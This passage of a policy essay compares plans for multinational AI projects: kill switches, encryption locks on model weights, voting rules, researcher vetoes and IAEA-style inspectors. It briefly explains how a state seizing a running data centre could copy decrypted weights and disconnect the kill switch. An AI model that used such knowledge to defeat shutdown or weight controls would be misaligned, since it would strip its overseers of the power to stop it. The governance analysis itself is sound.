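The two devices could work well together. If a shutdown clears the weights from the computers' memory, one founder can stop the system, but it takes four to keep it off, because six of the nine can agree to unlock the weights. With the error rates of the earlier seven-partner example, at least one founder would raise an alarm about 61% of safe systems. Four or more would do so for less than 1% of safe systems and 99.7% of dangerous ones. A mistaken stop would last only until six founders had compared their results and agreed to restart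 the system. This assumes independent tests and honest partners. The arrangement would also cause frequent short interruptions.

| Action | In MacAskill's proposal | In the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or resume a training run by vote | The US alone | The US alone |
| Stop the computers with a switch | Probably any founder | Not mentioned |
| Approve a model's deployment | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | Two-thirds of votes |
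| Block a model's deployment | The US, or any four founders | The US, or others with more than a third of votes |
| Unlock stored weights | Any six founders | Not mentioned |
| Keep stored weights locked | Any four founders | Not mentioned |

The lock gives the US no special role. Six allies could open it without American consent and run the model on the computers outside the US, which make up half the total, although they would lack the votes to deploy it. Four allies with perhaps 7.5% of the shares between them could keep the model locked even though the US had mostly paid for it. An American government might well therefore accept the voting rules but reject the lock.

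Encryption also protects stored weights better than weights in use. A model ordinarily has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy it. An American agency that took over a data centre while the model was running could keep a decrypted copy and would no longer need the other founders' parts of the key. It could also disconnect the kill switch. Chips that keep data encrypted in memory could make copying harder, but the founders would have to trust the chips' designers.

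Allies that accepted a bad bargain in an AGI project could not expect to correct it later, as Intelsat's members could. Like Intelsat's 1964 agreement, MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made a later negotiation attractive to Europe. A country that controlled AGI might instead be further ahead after five years. Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to promise future concessions if it expects its dominance to grow.

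The allies' best opportunity would therefore come before they signed. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition first, because the US depends on Dutch and other foreign suppliers for chips in a way that it never depended on allies for satellites. That advantage would fade once the suppliers had delivered, as with the parts for ITER.

### Plans that leave out the stop

Other designs for joint AI projects offer much less on halting. One of the most prominent, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the US altogether. The memo addresses what it calls AI bridge powers, countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little to compete alone. It estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing, China 15% and the EU 5%.

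Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions and leaders with "operational autonomy", because long searches for consensus have held back earlier international projects. They propose no stopping rule. A director with enough independence could probably order a halt, but the founders would still have to decide whether member governments could reverse it.

Two of the memo's aims would make a halt harder. It promises members guaranteed access to the joint models, so a government whose ministries relied on a model could object that withdrawing it broke the agreement. The memo also argues that withholding technology would be harder for a partnership than for a single country, because the partners' interests differ. This would benefit anyone who fears exclusion, but it would also make it harder to withhold a dangerous model.

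The memo leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. That choice would largely determine whether they could later withdraw a model.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company that would combine existing national laboratories and firms. The company would start with four partners rather than twenty and let managers make commercial decisions, so that it could act as fast as a single laboratory. The paper also rejects permanent national quotas for contributions. Doing without them might avoid the kind of quarrel over work that delayed the A320.

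Their plan calls for clear milestones and an orderly shutdown if the company fails to grow or deliver. This is a commercial test, like the one that ended the A380, and a company with a dangerous model and plenty of customers would pass it. The partners would share the early stages of training, and each country would finish and run its own version in local data centres, so the central company could stop work on the next model but would have trouble recalling the current one. Tan and colleagues suggest that countries could regulate these services as public utilities, with independent safety audits. A national regulator might then be able to order a halt, but only in its own country.

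The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would go further than MacAskill's project. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would matter more who could stop the consortium's work, because no other laboratory could show that a safer approach was possible. The proposal sets aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium.

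### A veto for researchers

All these plans give the main decisions to governments or managers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes also giving researchers and the people most exposed to harm a binding veto over how others use AI research. A committee could veto the transfer or deployment of a system, but only for reasons set in advance, such as credible plans for military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. The proposal includes appeals and protection against retaliation. In one example, the committee has at least two academics, an ethicist or policy expert, and two representatives of affected communities.

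The closest precedent for the veto is the institutional review board, which must approve medical research on people before it starts and can halt a study later. The American boards followed the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. As Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, the boards protect the people taking part in a study and have no authority over what others do with the results. A veto over AI would have to cover those later uses.

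Sahoo and colleagues support their case with a simple model in which responsibility weakens as more organisations share it. With six organisations and the model's default settings, only about 13% of the responsibility remains enforceable. With a veto the figure is 100%, but they built this into the model, so it illustrates their argument without testing it.

In a consortium, such a committee would be an additional veto player over release, probably with views outside the governments' core. It would therefore block some uses that every government wanted. That is the purpose of the proposal, but it also gives governments a strong reason to refuse it. The committee would help little during training, because Sahoo and colleagues say that the veto should not restrict inquiry. The director would still have to deal with a model that became dangerous inside the laboratory.

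### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some advocates of AI safety think a joint laboratory is the wrong thing to build. A new public laboratory would probably spend years catching up with private companies, so even a perfect power to halt it would not stop the most capable models. Merging the leading companies into one project would solve that problem, but their owners would resist, and it would be much harder than hiring inspectors. These critics think the world lacks enforcement more than research. They want governments to agree on limits for all developers, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance.

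The IAEA can warn of a violation but cannot stop it. Its inspectors report to a board, which can refer the violation to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate built this way might find a serious danger in an American or Chinese model and have to report it to a body where the developer's own government could veto any action. Sahoo and colleagues draw the same lesson from nuclear control, where powerful states can protect themselves and their allies.

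The IAEA's slow pace is another concern. Governments founded the agency in 1957, but it took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, and its projects take one to two years, according to Forethought's review of international organisations. Inspectors can count and seal uranium, but there are no agreed standards for auditing AI models, whose workings even their developers do not fully understand. The IAEA also deals with states, while private companies lead AI development.

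Nuclear inspection has still helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Sahoo and colleagues note that nine states have them, compared with forecasts of 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s, although alliances and security guarantees must account for part of the difference. Governments could also give AI inspectors more power than the IAEA has by requiring a current certificate for any large training run. Inspectors could then stop a run by declining to renew its certificate, much as the French regulator held up ITER. As with the Iran snapback, the countries with the most to lose would have to accept the rule in advance.

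Inspectors can examine models that their governments do not own, which the members of a joint laboratory cannot do by voting among themselves. The laboratory's members can hold switches and keys, which work faster than any report but only on their own model. MacAskill's plan has some of both, because it would also check large training runs outside the project. As long as private companies build the most capable models, an inspectorate with the power to withhold permission looks more useful than a joint laboratory. A joint laboratory would become more important if governments took over frontier development.

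Forethought has also outlined a halt that would not require a vote. Once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the US would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. The halt would depend on the US keeping its promise. A month is also very little time to draft treaties. Intelsat's founders negotiated unusually quickly, and they still took two years to get from the American law of 1962 to the signing of the interim agreements.

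In September 2026, 21 countries called for oversight of AI, but such a call does not give anyone the power to stop a model. Governments would still have to agree on who may inspect, which countries' companies must admit inspectors, and whether a model keeps running while they dispute the findings.
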